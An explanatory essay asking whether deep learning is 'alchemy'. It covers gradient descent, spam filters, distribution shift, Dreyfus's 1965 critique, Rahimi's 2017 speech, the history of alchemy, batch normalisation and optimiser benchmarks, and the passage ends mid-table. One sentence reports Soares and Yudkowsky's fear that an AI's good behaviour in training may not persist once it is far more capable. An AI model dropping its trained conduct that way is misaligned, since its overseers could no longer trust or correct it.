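# Is deep learning alchemy? The criticism that data-driven AI lacks theory and explicit knowledge

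## Deep learning, generalisation and explicit knowledge

Deep learning is the technique behind most current artificial intelligence, from chatbots to programs that predict the shapes of proteins. Engineers train a many-layered neural network by showing it examples and adjusting the numbers inside it to reduce its errors. Critics object that people find these methods by trial and error, with little theory, and that the systems are given examples when they should be given explicit knowledge. The researcher Ali Rahimi revived the word "alchemy" in a 2017 conference speech. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) describes the speech as a complaint about tricks that work well but that people don't understand well. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun replied that the charge was both insulting and wrong, because engineers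 have almost always built things before anyone had a theory of how they worked.

### Weights, loss and one step of training

A neural network is a long calculation. It passes numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, through layers of simple units called neurons to produce an answer. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the total, such as turning negative totals into zero. Training changes the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers of an image network might come to detect edges and the deeper ones faces or whole objects, though nobody programs those features in. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, has about 379 billion adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights.

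A network with one weight, y = wx, is enough to show how training works. Suppose there is a single training example, in which x is 2 and the right answer is 6. The weight starts at 1, so the network's answer is 2, which is 4 too low. The loss is the number that measures this error, and the goal of training is to reduce it. A common choice of loss is the square of the error, which here is 16.

Gradient descent repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It finds that direction from the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss changes as w changes. For the squared error, the slope is 2 × (wx − y) × x, which here is 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means the loss falls as w rises. The update subtracts the slope times a small step size, say 0.1, so the new weight is 1 + 1.6 = 2.6. The network now outputs 5.2, and the loss has dropped from 16 to 0.64.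 A second step takes the weight to 2.92 and the loss to about 0.03. The weight is approaching 3, which gives exactly 6.

The step size is a hyperparameter, a setting that people choose before training starts, like the number of layers. With a step size of 0.3, the weight would have jumped to 5.8, the loss would have risen to about 31, and every further step would have made things worse. In this toy case, a line of algebra shows in advance that training converges for any step size between 0 and 0.25. Real networks follow the same rule with a slope for every weight, but the algebra is no longer so simple. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), who are optimistic about theory, concede in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that people still discover training methods largely through trial and error.

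### How developers train a language model

To build a language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train a network to predict each token from those before it. The network outputs a probability for every possible next token. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, which is 0.69 if that probability was a half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another recent model, puts the amount of text used in this stage, called pre-training, at about 12.5 trillion tokens.

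After pretraining, a language model only continues text. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model may well follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common on the internet. Turning it into an assistant takes more training. In the recipe OpenAI published in 2022, the developers first trained the model on roughly ten thousand examples of instructions with good answers. Then people compared pairs of the model's answers, and the developers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and training changed the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Newer recipes add tasks where a program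 can check the result, such as mathematics and code.

Developers still determine the order and amount of these stages by experiment. When the *K2-Horizon* team applied its reinforcement learning on mathematics to its smallest model, the variety of the model's outputs collapsed, and the team solved this by alternating rounds of mathematics and coding. Researchers also disagree somewhat about how much the later stages add. Lambert thinks that a small amount of later-stage training mostly draws out abilities the model already gained in pre-training, but that this doesn't describe the heavy reinforcement learning in the leading models of 2026 well.

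### One task done both ways

In symbolic AI, a person writes down facts and rules in a formal language, and a program draws conclusions from them. The best-known examples are the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which held if–then rules from human specialists. Symbolic systems contain explicit knowledge, which is knowledge in a form that someone can read, check and change on its own, such as a rule, an equation or a causal diagram.

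In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) describes trying both approaches on junk e-mail. He first spent about six months writing rules. One simple rule, which flagged every message containing the word "click", caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the innocent mail. Anyone can read that rule, see how it goes wrong and amend it. But the last few percent of spam proved very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more innocent messages.

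So Graham switched to counting words. The new program counted how often each word occurred in about 4,000 spam messages and in 4,000 innocent ones, then used the counts to calculate the probability that a message containing the word was spam. For a new message, it picked the fifteen words whose probabilities were furthest from 0.5 and combined them by Bayes' rule. If two words have probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99, the combined probability is 0.97 × 0.99 divided by (0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.01), or 99.97%. On Graham's own mail, the program missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and flagged no innocent ones. It also used evidence that Graham had not thought of, such as "ff0000", the code for bright red text, which indicated spam as reliably as any pornographic word.

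This filter learned from examples, but it is still fairly easy to read because its knowledge is in a table with one word per row. A person could look up "click" and change its number. Deep learning has no such table. *DeepQuarantine for Suspicious Mail* (2020) describes a neural network whose developers set its weights by gradient descent on 120 million items of e-mail data. They then adjusted its threshold so that 99.8% of what it flagged really was spam, and at that setting it caught 82.3% of all the spam in the test. The network embodies a rule, since it can classify any message, but the rule is implicit in the weights. Each weight affects many classifications, and no single weight means "click". To change a classification, a developer usually has to change the examples or the hyperparameters and train the network again.

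### Inside and outside the training distribution

All these figures come from particular collections of mail, so it is unclear how far they apply to other mail. An inbox can be treated as a source that produces some kinds of message often and others rarely. The training distribution describes, in probabilities, the source of the training examples. Doing well on those examples is little evidence that a network will do well on new ones, because a flexible network can fit accidental details, such as the misspellings in one advertisement. The textbook chapter *Generalization* calls this overfitting, which it defines as fitting the training data more closely than the distribution behind them.

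Developers therefore hold some examples back and measure the error on those. If 10,000 test messages are fresh, independent draws from the distribution, then with 95% probability the error rate on them lies within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate. Four times as many messages would halve that margin. This guarantee holds for any filter, including one that nobody understands. That is a large part of why trial and error has worked so well in this field, because people can try almost anything and still measure reliably whether it helped. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, describes this routine as a variant of trial and error. It warns that the guarantee fails, at least formally, once developers use the same test data again and again to choose between models.

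The guarantee also covers only cases from the same distribution as the test data. For example, the curve y = sin(πx) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. A sufficiently flexible polynomial (a sum of powers of x with adjustable coefficients) can be fitted to pass through the curve at six points: x = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Its error stays below 0.002 everywhere between 0 and 1, so it would pass any held-out test with points from that range. But at x = 3 it gives about 112, when the true value is 0.

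Someone who had written down the formula with the sine in it would have been right at 3 as well. But the sine and the polynomial fit the six points equally well. The learner's inductive bias, here a built-in preference for polynomials, decides between solutions that fit the same data. The chapter *Generalization in Deep Learning* notes that any learning algorithm generalises better on some distributions and worse on others, so no bias suits every problem.

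A distribution shift is any difference between the conditions of training and use. Going from the range between 0 and 1 to x = 3 is an extreme example. Raschka, in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, counts distribution shifts among the most common problems when companies deploy these systems. Sometimes the inputs change, as when spammers adopt new wording. Sometimes the right answer changes for the same input, as when someone starts looking for a house and a mortgage offer is no longer junk to them. Out-of-distribution generalisation means performing well on cases that the training distribution would rarely or never produce.

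Spam filters constantly face messages unlike those they were built on, because spammers are trying to get past them. Written rules have the same problem, since a rule that looks for "click" fails when a spammer stops using the word. One of the learned filters that *AURA* (2026) reviews sorted mail almost perfectly on data like its own but lost 24 points on an unfamiliar collection from 2024, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. Gmail's filter fell from 0.97 to 0.89 on a combined score for precision and coverage after a language model rephrased the test messages. *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025) found that text-message filters performed much worse on the latest spam, though a large language model held up better.

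The best detector in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) carried over well to 913 fraudulent text messages that other people had collected and published in 2024. But the detector's own training collection ran from 2012 to 2024, and when the researchers mapped the messages by meaning, the 913 fell almost entirely inside the region that the training data already covered. Because the distribution had hardly changed, the result is a weak counterexample and little evidence about x = 3. Whether a test counts as out-of-distribution depends on what the training data contained, which can be very hard to establish for a model trained on trillions of tokens.

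### What the builders know and what the system knows

The complaints about theory and about explicit knowledge raise separate questions. The first is whether the builders know why training works. Simon and colleagues point out that every weight and every update can be measured, and they attribute the difficulty to the complexity of the process. The second is whether the trained system knows anything about its subject. "Know" is a contentious word for a machine, but for now it can mean that the system contains information about the subject that yields right answers in cases outside its training data.

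Whether people can explain how a system works is a separate question from whether the system has knowledge of its subject. Graham could explain every step of the word-counting filter, apart from a few constants found by trial and error. Yet the filter had no information about what an advertisement is. It once let through an obvious advertisement for web hosting because the message included "perl" and "python", programming languages often mentioned in Graham's ordinary mail. AlphaFold 2, a deep-learning system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is closer to the opposite case. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, and comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction are very accurate. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks it fair to trust its next prediction and even suggests that it may understand protein folding. Beisbart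 also observes that computer scientists struggle to explain why some AI models do so well on new data. A gap in the theory of training is therefore not, on its own, evidence that AlphaFold 2 has learned nothing about proteins.

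## What the comparison with alchemy claims

Before Rahimi, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had compared symbolic AI with alchemy in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper he wrote for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. His criticism was nearly the reverse of the one people now make about deep learning.

### Dreyfus on the programs of 1965

Dreyfus started from a 1957 prediction by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. Dreyfus found much the same pattern across the field, with quick success on easy cases and then very little progress. In chess, a program at Los Alamos played legal moves on a six-by-six board and beat a weak player, but the program that Simon wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw then lost to a ten-year-old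 novice in 1960. In translation, researchers soon had a mechanical dictionary that replaced words one at a time. Five government agencies spent about 16 million dollars over the next ten years, and the work mainly gave researchers a better idea of how hard the problem was.

Dreyfus thought the programs had stalled because people handle information in three ways that explicit, step-by-step programs leave out. He called one of these fringe consciousness. Simon had used a record of a chess player thinking aloud as evidence. In it, the player notices that an enemy rook is undefended and only then starts to work through possible moves. Simon believed that players find such things by a search guided by rules of thumb, but Dreyfus replied that nothing in the record showed a search. He thought cues from all over the board had made that area look interesting, without the player considering them one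 by one. Programs could only work through moves, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with each move ahead.

Another was the ability to tell what is essential to a problem from what is accidental. Simon's group had described a program that planned logical proofs by ignoring small differences between formulas. But the programmers themselves had first sorted its twelve rules into eight that mattered and four that didn't. A program that did the sorting would need its own way of telling what matters, and Dreyfus argued that this leads to an endless series of programs, each depending on a higher one.

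Finally, people have what Dreyfus called ambiguity tolerance, which lets them use words without settling exactly what they mean. He borrowed an example from the translation researcher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, in which little John is looking for his toy box and "the box was in the pen". Any reader knows that the pen is a playpen, because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Somebody would have to write down that fact for a computer, along with all the others like it, and Bar-Hillel thought there were infinitely many.

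Dreyfus concluded that digital computers would do well only where the rules are explicit and the possibilities few. He thought chess and Go would stay mostly out of reach, and everyday language entirely so, until someone built "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only example. He compared the early AI programs to the alchemists' success in distilling quicksilver (mercury) from what seemed to be dirt, after which they spent hundreds of years trying to turn lead into gold. People eventually made gold from lead by changing atomic nuclei, which no improvement in the alchemists' methods would have achieved.

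Dreyfus faulted AI because people had to spell out every fact and rule, whereas later critics fault deep learning for having no facts or rules spelled out. Both complaints could be right. Dreyfus thought that good chess requires both noticing what matters on the board and working through the moves, so a system might fail by lacking either ability. But the failures he listed are evidence about written rules, and they don't support calls for more of them.

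### Papert's reply and the fate of the predictions

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, where Dreyfus also taught, wrote a long and scornful reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He objected that the evidence of stagnation came almost entirely from the earliest programs, many of them probably full of bugs, and was far too little to support a comparison with the history of alchemy. He also objected that Dreyfus ignored quantities. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program can explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves deep. Even with only five legal moves at each turn, that would be 5²⁰ sequences, or about 95 trillion, which would take three years at a million a second. Papert added that Dreyfus had not asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed where the small machines of the 1950s had failed.

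Papert used the name "unthinkable fallacy" for concluding that no method exists because you can't imagine one. Dreyfus had argued that a computer can't interpret words in context, because it would have to settle every word before it could settle any. By the same reasoning, Papert pointed out, nobody could solve the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, since x depends on y and y on x. Yet adding the two gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. Papert admitted that ambiguity in language was a serious practical problem, but he thought Dreyfus often held machines to a superhuman standard. For example, Dreyfus had complained that a program betting on horses might overlook an allergy to goldenrod, a mistake human gamblers make too.

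Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Before his next article on the subject was out, he lost badly to a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, in a game Papert arranged. He protested that he had been describing chess programs at the time, not making a prediction. But he had also written that the boundary of what computers could do was near, and AlphaZero, a deep-learning program from Google, contradicts that claim. Cappelen and Dever (2021) note in *Making AI Intelligible* that it reached superhuman levels in chess, Go and shogi. The prediction about everyday language failed as well, since chatbots running on digital computers routinely handle sentences like Bar-Hillel's. Simon's prediction of a computer chess champion by 1967 also failed.

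Part of Dreyfus's diagnosis was right. Computers finally handled language well by using a neural network whose knowledge nobody had written down. Dreyfus quoted a guess by the mathematician Claude Shannon that such tasks might need a computer in which "single components do not carry out simple, easily described functions", which fairly describes the weights in a neural network. But Dreyfus wrongly supposed that this would take a non-digital machine, when an ordinary computer can run such a network as a program. Papert was right that size mattered, but he wrongly dismissed as romantics the people who expected intelligence to emerge from machines that were randomly connected, self-organising or "merely unintelligible".

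### The 2017 speech and a further charge

Rahimi gave the speech on receiving a "test of time" award, which honours an older paper of lasting influence, and had prepared it with a co-author, the computer scientist Ben Recht. In the passages that Cappelen and Dever quote, Rahimi credited alchemists with inventing metallurgy, medicines, textile dyes and modern glass-making. But he added that alchemists also believed they could turn base metals into gold and that leeches cured diseases, and that scientists had to abandon most alchemical theories to arrive at the physics and chemistry of the 1700s. His complaint was that a method can work for a long time while its users are wrong about why it works, which he thought mattered more as the stakes rose. He said alchemy was fine for photo-sharing services, but not for systems that "govern health care and our participation in civil debate".

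Many listeners, including LeCun, took "alchemy" as an insult. Recht (2017) explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that he and Rahimi had meant it as a name for a way of working that gets practical results. By rigour they mainly meant better experiments, rather than more theorems. They wanted researchers to isolate puzzling effects and find their causes, as physicists do, instead of trying things until one beats a benchmark, which is a standard test for comparing systems. They thought "because it worked" should be the justification of last resort, but they did not want the field to slow down.

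The philosophers Cappelen and Dever agree with Rahimi and add that nobody has a theory of what an AI's outputs mean. They imagine a program called SmartCredit, which turns data about a woman named Lucie into the number 550, and a bank that refuses her a mortgage because of it. The bank can show Lucie every calculation in the network, but it can't tell her what makes 550 an assessment of her creditworthiness rather than just the result of a calculation. A developer might answer that the number means nothing and that the bank uses it because the program is reliable. Cappelen and Dever reply that this is also a claim about meaning and needs an argument.

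The words on the screen don't settle what a program's output means either. In another of their examples, a program that examines moles prints "Malignancy chance = 73%". If a programmer had made it print a murder verdict instead, it would still be a skin cancer detector rather than legal software. The sceptic in their dialogue says this is because of how the developers trained it, which is already the start of a theory of meaning.

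The puzzle matters in practice, although for many purposes a bank can ignore it and count how many people with a score of 550 fail to repay. In the story, the developers trained SmartCredit on millions of old cases to match the scores that human assessors had given. So 550 might mean that Lucie is likely to default, or that one of those assessors would have given her a low score. These two readings differ where the assessors were prejudiced or the economy has since changed.

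### What alchemists did

The popular picture of alchemy is cruder than Rahimi's. A news report cited by Willison (2018) describes AI researchers resorting to hearsay "like medieval alchemists" and quotes François Chollet, a computer scientist then at Google, on "folklore and magic spells". Principe (2013), a historian of chemistry, argues in *The Secrets of Alchemy* that it is a misconception that alchemists mixed things more or less at random in the hope of gold. Zosimos of Panopolis, who worked in Egypt around the year 300, guided his experiments with theories, which he adjusted to fit his observations. He noticed that the white vapour of sulphur whitens most substances but produces something yellow when it combines with mercury, which is also white. He scolded other alchemists for not investigating this first, and Recht asks something similar of machine-learning researchers.

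The belief in making gold had reasons behind it too. *Gold, Secrecy, and Prestige*, a review of Principe's book in Distillations, explains that alchemists took metals to be compounds of mercury and sulphur in varying amounts. Lead ore often contains silver, and silver ore often contains gold, so it looked as if metals slowly ripened underground into nobler ones. Someone who believed this could reasonably try to imitate the process in a furnace. Dreyfus's story about quicksilver leaves out this theory, which was false but fitted the evidence alchemists had and did much to keep them going. Chemists gave up gold-making as it became disreputable in the early 18th century, when there was still no scientific reason to think it impossible.

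Some alchemists were also careful experimenters. In *Alchemy Tried in the Fire*, Newman and Principe studied the laboratory notebooks of George Starkey, a 17th-century American who taught chemistry to Robert Boyle, and found them quantitative and closely reasoned. Starkey admired the Flemish alchemist and physician Joan Baptista van Helmont, who held that weight is always conserved. According to the review of the book in American Scientist, people too often credit this idea to Lavoisier, who lived a century later. *Helmont and the Question of Experimental Modernism* (Ducheyne, 2015) describes how van Helmont filled a large glass bottle with ice, melted the neck shut and set it on a balance to show that air cannot turn into water.

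Van Helmont is also a poor fit for the remark about leeches, because he opposed bloodletting. He challenged orthodox doctors to take 200 or 500 poor patients with fevers and other illnesses and divide them by lot. He would treat one half without bloodletting and they would treat the other in their own way, to see "how many funerals each of us will have". *van Helmont's proposal for a randomised comparison of treating fevers* dates the challenge to about 1643 and notes its reputation as the first proposal for a randomised clinical trial.

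Alchemists look worse when it comes to publishing. Starkey wrote up his careful work in allegories under a false name, which is the opposite of the shared explanations that Recht wants. Principe discusses a recipe from about 1350 by the friar John of Rupescissa that fails in a modern laboratory because it omits common salt. John may have left the salt out on purpose, or his saltpetre may have been impure enough to contain it already. In the second case, the recipe worked because of an unlisted ingredient and would have failed with purer saltpetre.

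The history therefore counts against the image of alchemy as folklore and spells, but it fits Rahimi's version fairly well, since he said in the speech that alchemists had theories and that those theories had to be abandoned. Having a false theory is a different fault from having none, so taking the comparison seriously means looking in deep learning for confident explanations that turn out to be wrong, as well as for missing ones.

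### Four claims in one word

Alchemy was several things at once, so the word carries several accusations. Four of them matter here, and each makes sense as a premise that evidence could support or undermine:

1. The builders lack theory. The people who develop deep-learning systems cannot explain why their methods work or predict, before trying a new one, whether it will.
2. The systems lack explicit knowledge. A trained network contains nothing that a person could read and amend like a written rule.
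3. The goal is out of reach by this route. More data, more computing power and further refinement of the same methods will never produce a machine that matches people across the whole range of intellectual tasks.
4. The results are unreliable in new conditions. A good record on the training distribution gives little reason to expect good results after a distribution shift.

Rahimi and Recht hold the first claim, but they would accept good experiments as readily as theorems. Cappelen and Dever also hold it and extend it to the meaning of outputs, but they don't want a return to symbolic AI. Dreyfus held the third claim, about digital computers, and would probably have rejected the second. Critics who hold the second claim include the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who favours combining networks with symbolic methods, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who favours causal diagrams. Rahimi's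 wish for "reliable, verifiable knowledge" behind important systems at least implies the fourth. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warn that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, also use the comparison. They fear that an AI's good behaviour in training will not last once it is far more capable.

None of these claims entails any of the others, because each could be true while the other three are false, if the goal is whatever a given system is for. Suppose a program finds the formula y = sin(πx) by blind trial and error, and its builders can't say why the search succeeded. They lack theory, but the formula is explicit, it is what they were after, and it is right for every x. Mathematicians completely understand the polynomial that passes through six points of the same curve, anyone can read its coefficients, and it does its job between 0 and 1, but it is useless at x = 3.

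Dreyfus's own paper contains a case in which only the third claim is true. The logician Hao Wang wrote a program that proved, in under five minutes, all 52 theorems that Simon's group had chosen as a test. Wang knew why it worked, its rules were explicit, and it could handle other theorems of the same kind, but it brought no progress toward translating ordinary English. The second claim could be true alone if theorists fully understood training and could prove that some network does its job under every shift that matters, but the network's weights were still unreadable.

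The claims can still be evidence for one another. Someone who doesn't know why a method works will find it hard to predict when it will stop working, as a user of John's recipe would have found on buying purer saltpetre. But the fourth claim follows from the first only if testing can't make up for the missing explanation. A developer who can test a system in the new conditions may find out whether it works there without learning why.

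## Do practitioners know why their methods work?

In the 2017 speech, Rahimi gave two main examples to support the charge that builders lack theory. One was a tiny network on which gradient descent seemed to get stuck. The other was batch normalisation, which most of the field used and Rahimi thought nobody understood. Only batch normalisation turned out to be good evidence for the charge.

### Gradient descent that seems to get stuck

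The network has two layers and omits the simple fixed function normally applied to each neuron's sum, so it only multiplies its input by one matrix (a rectangular table of numbers) and then by another. It is trained to reproduce the effect of a fixed matrix A, which turns lists of six numbers into lists of ten. A perfect solution exists, so the loss could fall to zero. *Gradient Descent Doesn't Find a Local Minimum*, the code notebook accompanying Recht's follow-up post, ran gradient descent and a popular variant for 3,000 steps. The loss fell by a few orders of magnitude but never reached zero.

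Rahimi meant A's huge condition number, 10²⁰ in the speech, to make the example hard. A matrix's condition number is the largest factor by which it stretches any input, divided by the smallest. A loss also has a condition number, which is its largest curvature divided by its smallest. Curvature is how quickly the slope changes as a weight changes.

Suppose the loss is ½(100a² + b²), where a and b are the distances of two weights from their best values. The slope is 100a in one direction and b in the other, so the condition number is 100. A step size of 0.02 or more would stop a from shrinking. With a step size of 0.01, a falls to zero at once, but b only falls to 0.99b. Each step removes 1% of b, and 0.99⁴⁶⁰ is about 0.01, so a hundredfold reduction takes about 460 steps. Grosse, in *A Toy Model*, a set of lecture notes, derives the general rule that the number of steps grows in proportion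 to the condition number. At 10⁵ the same reduction would take about 460,000 steps. At 10²⁰ it would take nearly 15 million years at a million steps a second. (In a two-layer network the curvature also changes as the weights change, so these figures are only a guide.)

An ordinary computer can't carry out the last of those calculations. Double precision, the usual format for careful numerical work, keeps about 16 significant digits, so if an update should change b by one part in 10²⁰, rounding leaves b unchanged. Rounding also spoils the matrix. If A stretches one input by 1 and another by 10⁻²⁰, errors of around 10⁻¹⁶ in its stored entries are ten thousand times larger than the smaller stretch. The stored matrix then can't be distinguished from one that flattens the second input completely, which would be a problem for any method. The problem would matter little, though, because ignoring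 that input altogether would add only about 10⁻⁴⁰ to the squared error. A stall at 10²⁰ therefore can't show that there is anything mysterious about gradient descent.

Recht conceded that a colleague had found the number high, and replied that 10⁵ gave similar behaviour. That answers the rounding problem, but the notebook has another. Its code builds A by multiplying the ten rows of a random matrix by evenly spaced factors, the largest 100,000 times the smallest. Because the spacing is even, only one factor is tiny, and the other nine fall within a ninefold range. Those nine rows are enough to determine how A acts on its six inputs, so the true condition number is usually in the tens or low hundreds, whatever figure the user types in. If Rahimi built the matrix for the speech in the same way, that would explain why 10²⁰ and 10⁵ behaved alike.

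*The failure of gradient descent*, a small independent re-run, sets the stretching factors directly. With a condition number of 3 or 4, gradient descent settled in about 20 passes through the data, though at a higher loss than Newton's method, which also uses the curvature. With 10,000 added to one factor, gradient descent needed far smaller steps and converged slowly, as Grosse's rule predicts. *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Du and Hu, 2019) proves a similar rule for linear networks of any depth. If the layers are wide enough, gradient descent reaches the best solution in a number of steps proportional to the condition number of the input data. Rahimi's network has only six units in its middle layer, far too few for the theorem to apply, and 3,000 steps are too few to show whether a run is stuck or just slow.

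The notebook proposes Levenberg–Marquardt, an older method that solves a set of equations at each step to find the best joint change to all the weights. This is easy with the network's 96 weights, but with a billion weights, a full table of their pairwise interactions would have 10¹⁸ entries. People accept gradient descent's slowness because the alternatives require too much computing power and memory, so its use here isn't a sign of ignorance.

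Recht withdrew another of the speech's examples, in which a change in rounding had ruined a training run, because the cause was a software bug. A colleague traced the failure to a setting in Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, that had gone from 0.999 to 1 and caused divisions by zero. Recht stood by two reports from users of TensorFlow, Google's software for neural networks, in which adding the same numbers in a different order led training to a very different solution.

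### Batch normalisation and its first explanation

Developers usually train a network on a small batch of examples at a time. Batch normalisation takes each neuron's outputs across the batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Outputs of 2, 4, 6 and 8 become about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then multiplies the results by one learned number and adds another, so training can undo the normalisation where that helps. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) used the method to match the accuracy of a leading image classifier in one-fourteenth of the training steps.

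Ioffe and Szegedy thought that batch normalisation sped up training by reducing what they called internal covariate shift. As the early layers learn, the outputs they pass on change, so each later layer has to keep adjusting to new inputs. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt points out in an ACM Queue article he co-wrote that they never specified how to measure this change. Other researchers repeated the explanation as fact anyway, and one paper published the same year as theirs called it "well known". Steinhardt admits that he has published similar speculation.

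Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation that batch normalisation helps by keeping each layer's inputs stable. They trained an image network with random noise added after its batch-normalisation layers. The mean and spread of the noise changed at every step, so later layers received less stable inputs than in a network without normalisation. Training still went almost as well as with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than without it. When they added the same amount of noise to the network without normalisation, it didn't train at all.

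Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much the slope for one layer changes when the layers before it update, because a defender of the original account might object that the mean and spread of a layer's inputs are the wrong measures of the shift. By this standard, batch normalisation often increased the shift. In a 25-layer linear network, the normalised version had a large shift and the plain version had almost none, yet the normalised version trained far better.

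Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. The slope at one point then remains a good guide further away, so developers can use larger training steps. In their image network, batch normalisation reduced the change in slope along the direction of a step by a factor of up to nearly a hundred, especially early in training. Several other ways of normalising worked about as well, even though they made the layers' inputs less stable than in a plain network. The researchers also proved a bound on how steep the loss can be when a network has one added batch-normalisation layer. The bound is tighter when the layer's raw outputs vary widely compared with the learned multiplier, which they found to be common in practice. But developers can't use the bound to predict how many steps the technique will save in a given network.

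Grosse argues that batch normalisation was never alchemy, because its inventors worked from a principle that people already understood. Suppose a linear model has two uncorrelated inputs, both with mean zero, and the first has ten times the standard deviation of the second. The loss then curves 100 times more sharply for the first weight than for the second, so the condition number is 100 and gradient descent needs 460 steps for the second weight. Dividing each input by its standard deviation reduces the condition number to 1, and gradient descent can finish in one step. Ioffe and Szegedy cited earlier work on this effect and extended normalisation from the network's inputs to every layer.

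I'll grant Grosse's point about the invention, one might say, and still ask about the success.

Hidden layers keep changing during training, and nobody in 2015 had shown that the argument for fixed inputs also applied to them. The inventors had a sound reason to try the method, but their explanation of why it worked was mostly wrong, which is close to what Rahimi said about alchemists.

### What Rahimi and Recht mean by rigour

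The work that won Rahimi and Recht their award had a similar gap, which they closed. It concerned kernel methods, which make predictions by comparing a new case with the training examples, using a similarity score called a kernel. With a million examples, there are about 500 billion pairs to score. In 2007 Rahimi and Recht replaced the scores with random features, such as the cosines of random mixtures of the inputs. Multiplying two cases' features together and averaging gives an estimate of their similarity, with a typical error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√D for D features. An error of 1% therefore requires about 10,000 features, and their first bound required tens of thousands, but a few hundred were enough in their experiments.

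Although the method already worked, they kept analyzing it in later papers. They stopped treating the features as a copy of the kernel and treated them as random building blocks, which training combines into a single prediction rule. They then bounded the error of that rule directly. A rule can predict well even if many of the similarity scores are off by more than 1%, which helps explain why hundreds of features can be enough.

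Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, describes the trouble with deep learning as one of teaching. Experienced builders have gained good intuitions from many experiments, but newcomers see something like magic because people talk about whole systems instead of small parts. Rahimi asks the experts for "simple experiments, simple theorems" that would pass on what they know. The noise experiment on batch normalisation is a good example of what he asks for, and he and Recht commented on a draft of the paper reporting it.

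### Gains that vanish under equal tuning

Researchers have to establish that a new method works better before they can ask why. Suppose two methods are equally good, and a researcher tries 20 settings of the new one and one setting of the old one. If all 21 scores vary by chance in the same way, the new method will have the best score 20 times out of 21. *Winner's Curse?* (Sculley, Snoek and colleagues, 2018), which Rahimi co-wrote, collects cases in which reported gains disappeared once researchers tuned the older methods as carefully as the new ones. *Show Your Work* (2019) makes the same complaint and cites Melis and colleagues, who found that an older type of language model could beat newer designs after thorough tuning.

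Sculley and colleagues wanted researchers to report how they tuned each method and to run further checks. One is ablation, which means removing or changing the parts of a system one at a time to see which matter. If a network improves after researchers add a layer and change the step size, ablation can show that the improvement came entirely from the step size.

Another recommended practice is sliced analysis, which reports results separately for different kinds of case. Imagine a spam filter whose accuracy rises from 96% to 98% on English mail but falls from 90% to 70% on the 5% of mail in other languages. Its overall accuracy rises from 95.7% to 96.6%, so anyone who saw only that figure would miss the drop. Sanity checks are also recommended, in which researchers try inputs that differ from the test set and for which they know roughly what should happen.

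These checks can show which part of a system produces a gain and where the gain fails, but not always why. Hutson's report in *Science*, *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, separates Rahimi's complaint from the field's trouble with reproducing results. Other people may be able to reproduce an experiment's result without knowing why the experiment gives that result.

### Faster optimisers for language models

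The same problem came up with optimisers, the rules that turn slopes into weight changes. The standard optimiser for language models is AdamW, a version of Adam. It divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's slopes have been, and it also pulls the weights slightly toward zero (weight decay). Because pre-training is expensive, researchers have proposed many replacements, usually claiming that these train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

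Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimiser by changing one hyperparameter at a time and keeping any change that helped, until no further change did. This took too much compute for the largest models, so they predicted the settings for those from the results on smaller models. They defined an optimiser's speed-up as the amount of text AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount that optimiser needs.

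| Optimiser | Claimed speed-up | Speed-up against well-tuned AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2× | about 1.3× on small models, 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters |
| SOAP | 1.4× | about 1.3× on small models, 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters |
| Mars | 2× | under 1.2× on average |
| Cautious AdamW | 2× | under 1.2× on average |
| Sophia | 2× | no significant gain below 0.5 billion parameters |

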